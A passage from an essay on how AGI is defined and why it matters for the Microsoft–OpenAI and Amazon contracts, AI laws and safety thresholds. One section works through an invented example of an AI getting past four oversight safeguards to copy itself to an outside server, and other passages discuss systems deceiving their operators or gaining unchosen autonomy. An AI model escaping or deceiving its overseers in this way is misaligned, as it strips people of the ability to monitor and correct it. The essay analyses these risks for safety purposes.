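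| Who gains from a low threshold? | OpenAI | OpenAI, but by less | Neither |

The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but the panel still needed a definition. Neither company's announcement gave one, and in February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition "remains the same". If the panel had no definition to apply, it would have had to choose among the many that researchers have proposed.

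The choice of definition could still have been expensive. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. If that revenue were $50 billion a year (an invented figure), a definition that delayed verification by two years would have brought Microsoft an extra $20 billion.

The April 2026 announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says that the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause is dead, and The Decoder reports that it is gone. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman confirmed that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler. OpenAI could therefore welcome people to the AGI era without affecting Microsoft's rights, though the same words might have started a legal dispute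 a year earlier.

AGI may still matter in OpenAI's contract with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at first and up to $35 billion later. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the later investment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone. The public filing confirms that a stock market listing would oblige Amazon to pay, but GeekWire found that the other milestone is blacked out.

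Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire takes this as a sign that the hidden milestone isn't AGI. But his remark doesn't rule out AGI, because a deal in which AGI triggers a payment doesn't stop when AGI is reached. If the milestone is AGI, OpenAI again gains from a low threshold, because Amazon would have to pay within five business days. With a high threshold, Amazon might never have to pay, since the obligation expires at the end of 2028.

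### Laws without a definition of AGI

Two AI laws avoid these problems by leaving AGI out. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't require them to match human performance, so even the language models of 2023 would qualify. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold for "frontier models" at 10²⁶.

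Developers can apply a threshold based on the number of calculations used to train a model without agreeing on what intelligence is. Microsoft and OpenAI used this kind of threshold in October 2025 to limit the models that Microsoft could build if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before AGI was declared. But the amount of computing used in training only roughly indicates what a model can do. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

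### Danger before AGI

Alignment is the work of making AI pursue what its developers and users intend. Along with other safety work, such as preventing misuse, it needs thresholds that show when a system requires stronger precautions. AGI is an obvious candidate, but Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. Besides Recursive AI, which could do all of AI research by itself, they include:

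- **Pandemic AI**, which can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI**, which can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy grids.
- **Self-sustaining AI**, which can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Replacement AI**, which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, and so makes human labour economically obsolete.

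Each kind of harm requires particular abilities, and a system with a jagged profile can have those abilities while lacking many others. For example, a system that can't keep a beat could still design an infectious virus. If a company waited for a full score on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test before introducing safeguards against biological weapons, they could come too late.

There is some evidence that dangerous abilities arrive before AGI. METR cites OpenAI's tests of its 2024 model o1, in which graders preferred the newest models' instructions for biological and chemical threats to experts' 72 percent of the time. Hardly anyone called o1 AGI. But Pandemic AI has to produce the pathogen as well as describe the process, and laboratory work can fail in ways that a written plan doesn't show. METR concludes that the risks of AGI could emerge from earlier systems "to lesser degrees".

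Replacement AI would probably come after AGI, because it needs robots as well as intelligence. A society that waited for Replacement AI before preparing for mass unemployment would be late, since a machine that did only office work could put many people out of work before then.

### Why breadth makes a system harder to oversee

The case for separate categories is weaker when the danger is losing control of a system. Preventing that usually involves several different safeguards, and a system needs several different abilities to get past them all.

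Suppose an AI would have to defeat four safeguards to copy itself to an outside server. A program watches the network, an engineer reviews the AI's code, an accountant approves payments for servers, and a manager questions the AI about its work. An AI that specializes in hacking has a 99 percent chance of defeating the network monitor but only a 10 percent chance against each of the others. A generalist AI has a 70 percent chance against each of the four. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the outcomes are independent.

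| System | Chance of defeating all four | Chance of defeating at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.1% | 99% |
| Generalist | 24% | 99% |

The generalist is worse at hacking but about 240 times as likely to get past all four safeguards. If defeating any one of them is enough to cause the harm, the two are equally dangerous. Breadth therefore matters most when causing harm requires defeating every safeguard.

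People are also likely to give a broadly capable system more power. METR warns that AGI systems running major corporate, military or government functions would have resources they could use for sabotage if their goals differed from people's. An employer might well give control of the payroll to a system that could do most office jobs, but wouldn't give it to a pathogen-design program.

To judge whether a system could deceive its overseers, I think it is best to compare it with those overseers, equipped with whatever tools they have. A machine could fall short of experts in most fields and still be better than its overseers at the skills needed to deceive them. It could also be AGI by Legg's definition and remain easy for a well-equipped team to monitor. In both cases, we would misjudge the danger if we used a definition based on typical adults.

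### Risks at each level and the choice of autonomy

Morris and colleagues attach different risks to different levels of their matrix instead of looking for one dangerous threshold.

| Level of general AI | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Emerging and Competent | People misuse the system, deliberately or by accident, and it does some tasks incorrectly |
| Expert | Machines displace workers and disrupt the economy, although incorrect work becomes less of a problem |
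| Exceptional and superintelligence | A system that outperforms its operators deceives them in pursuit of a badly specified goal, or the first country with superintelligence gains a large military advantage |

The risks that Morris and colleagues expect support both sides of the argument about breadth. They expect misuse from narrow systems and weak general ones, as Hendrycks and colleagues' categories would suggest, but they expect deception mainly from systems that are better than their operators at a broad range of tasks.

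The levels can still mislead, because a system's rating reflects how well it does *most* tasks. A model that was Competent overall but brilliant at virology would be in the first row, where the risks sound mild. Morris and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that the order in which a system acquires skills matters, since it could be dangerous for a system to become strong at chemical engineering before it is strong at ethical reasoning. They also suggest linking their levels to the dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's safety policy, whose first version tied specific precautions to such capabilities.

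How much freedom a system has is a separate choice. Morris and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy: no AI, and AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. For example, a hospital could have an Expert-level system give an opinion on a scan when a doctor asked, or let the same system order treatment by itself. The main danger of using it as a consultant is that doctors trust it too much. If it ordered treatment as an agent, it could act on a mistake or a misaligned goal before anyone noticed.

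A weaker system with full control of a hospital could do more harm than a stronger one that only answers questions, which is a good reason not to treat "AGI" as a measure of danger. But people can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability only while they can enforce the limits they set. A system that deceives its operators, as Morris and colleagues fear at the higher levels, could gain autonomy that nobody chose to give it. Competition may also lead companies to grant more autonomy than they think is safe.

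OpenAI's leaders now favour a series of thresholds too. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman called in November 2026 for AI companies to agree on how intelligent they will let superintelligence become, and to put safeguards in place before each new step in capability. Such a rule could work even if the companies disagreed about which step was AGI, but they would still have to agree on what counted as a step.

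### Whether to drop the term

If contracts, laws and safety policies work better with other thresholds, perhaps people should stop using the term AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this conclusion in their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone". They argue that no single capability threshold will suddenly change AI's effects, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on. They contrast this with the first nuclear test, which proved at once that the weapon worked.

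One of their reasons is that economic effects depend on adoption. A hospital that buys a capable system still has to reorganise its work, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes, which can take years. Another is that capability isn't the same as power, and society can limit the power it gives to a capable machine.

When "AGI is not a milestone" was published, the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was an exception to its thesis, because declaring AGI would have had immediate consequences. Those consequences came only from the contract, so the clause's removal makes the essay's description more accurate. The essay's argument about power is less secure, since a sufficiently capable system might acquire power that people had meant to withhold. That could happen gradually, though, so it doesn't show that AGI is a milestone.

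Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus by making people who want different things appear to share a goal. They also argue that it lets researchers put off hard decisions about what a system is for by saying that it will be general. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, with a larger role for people outside the field in choosing them. A team that set out to help doctors diagnose rare diseases, for instance, would know which patients to study and which errors mattered most.

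Specific goals also have drawbacks. The systems built to meet them might never fit together, as Pennachin and Goertzel feared, and researchers working only on separate projects could neglect abilities that would help with all of them.

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered the complaint about vagueness by comparing AGI to the Bay Area as a driving destination. A driver leaving Chicago can head for "the Bay Area" because San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose all lie in roughly the same direction. She needs an address only when she reaches California.

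The comparison works well for much of AI's history. Moving from chess programs to language models that could attempt almost any written task was progress under nearly every definition of AGI. The comparison works less well for people such as Bach, who wants a system that learns from very little data. For him, training larger models on more text may have been the wrong approach from the beginning.

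The comparison also gives companies a reason to change contract terms that depend on AGI's arrival. In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI could write "AGI" into a contract because neither expected to need the exact boundary soon. By 2026 they preferred the fixed dates 2030 and 2032, which don't require them to agree on a definition.
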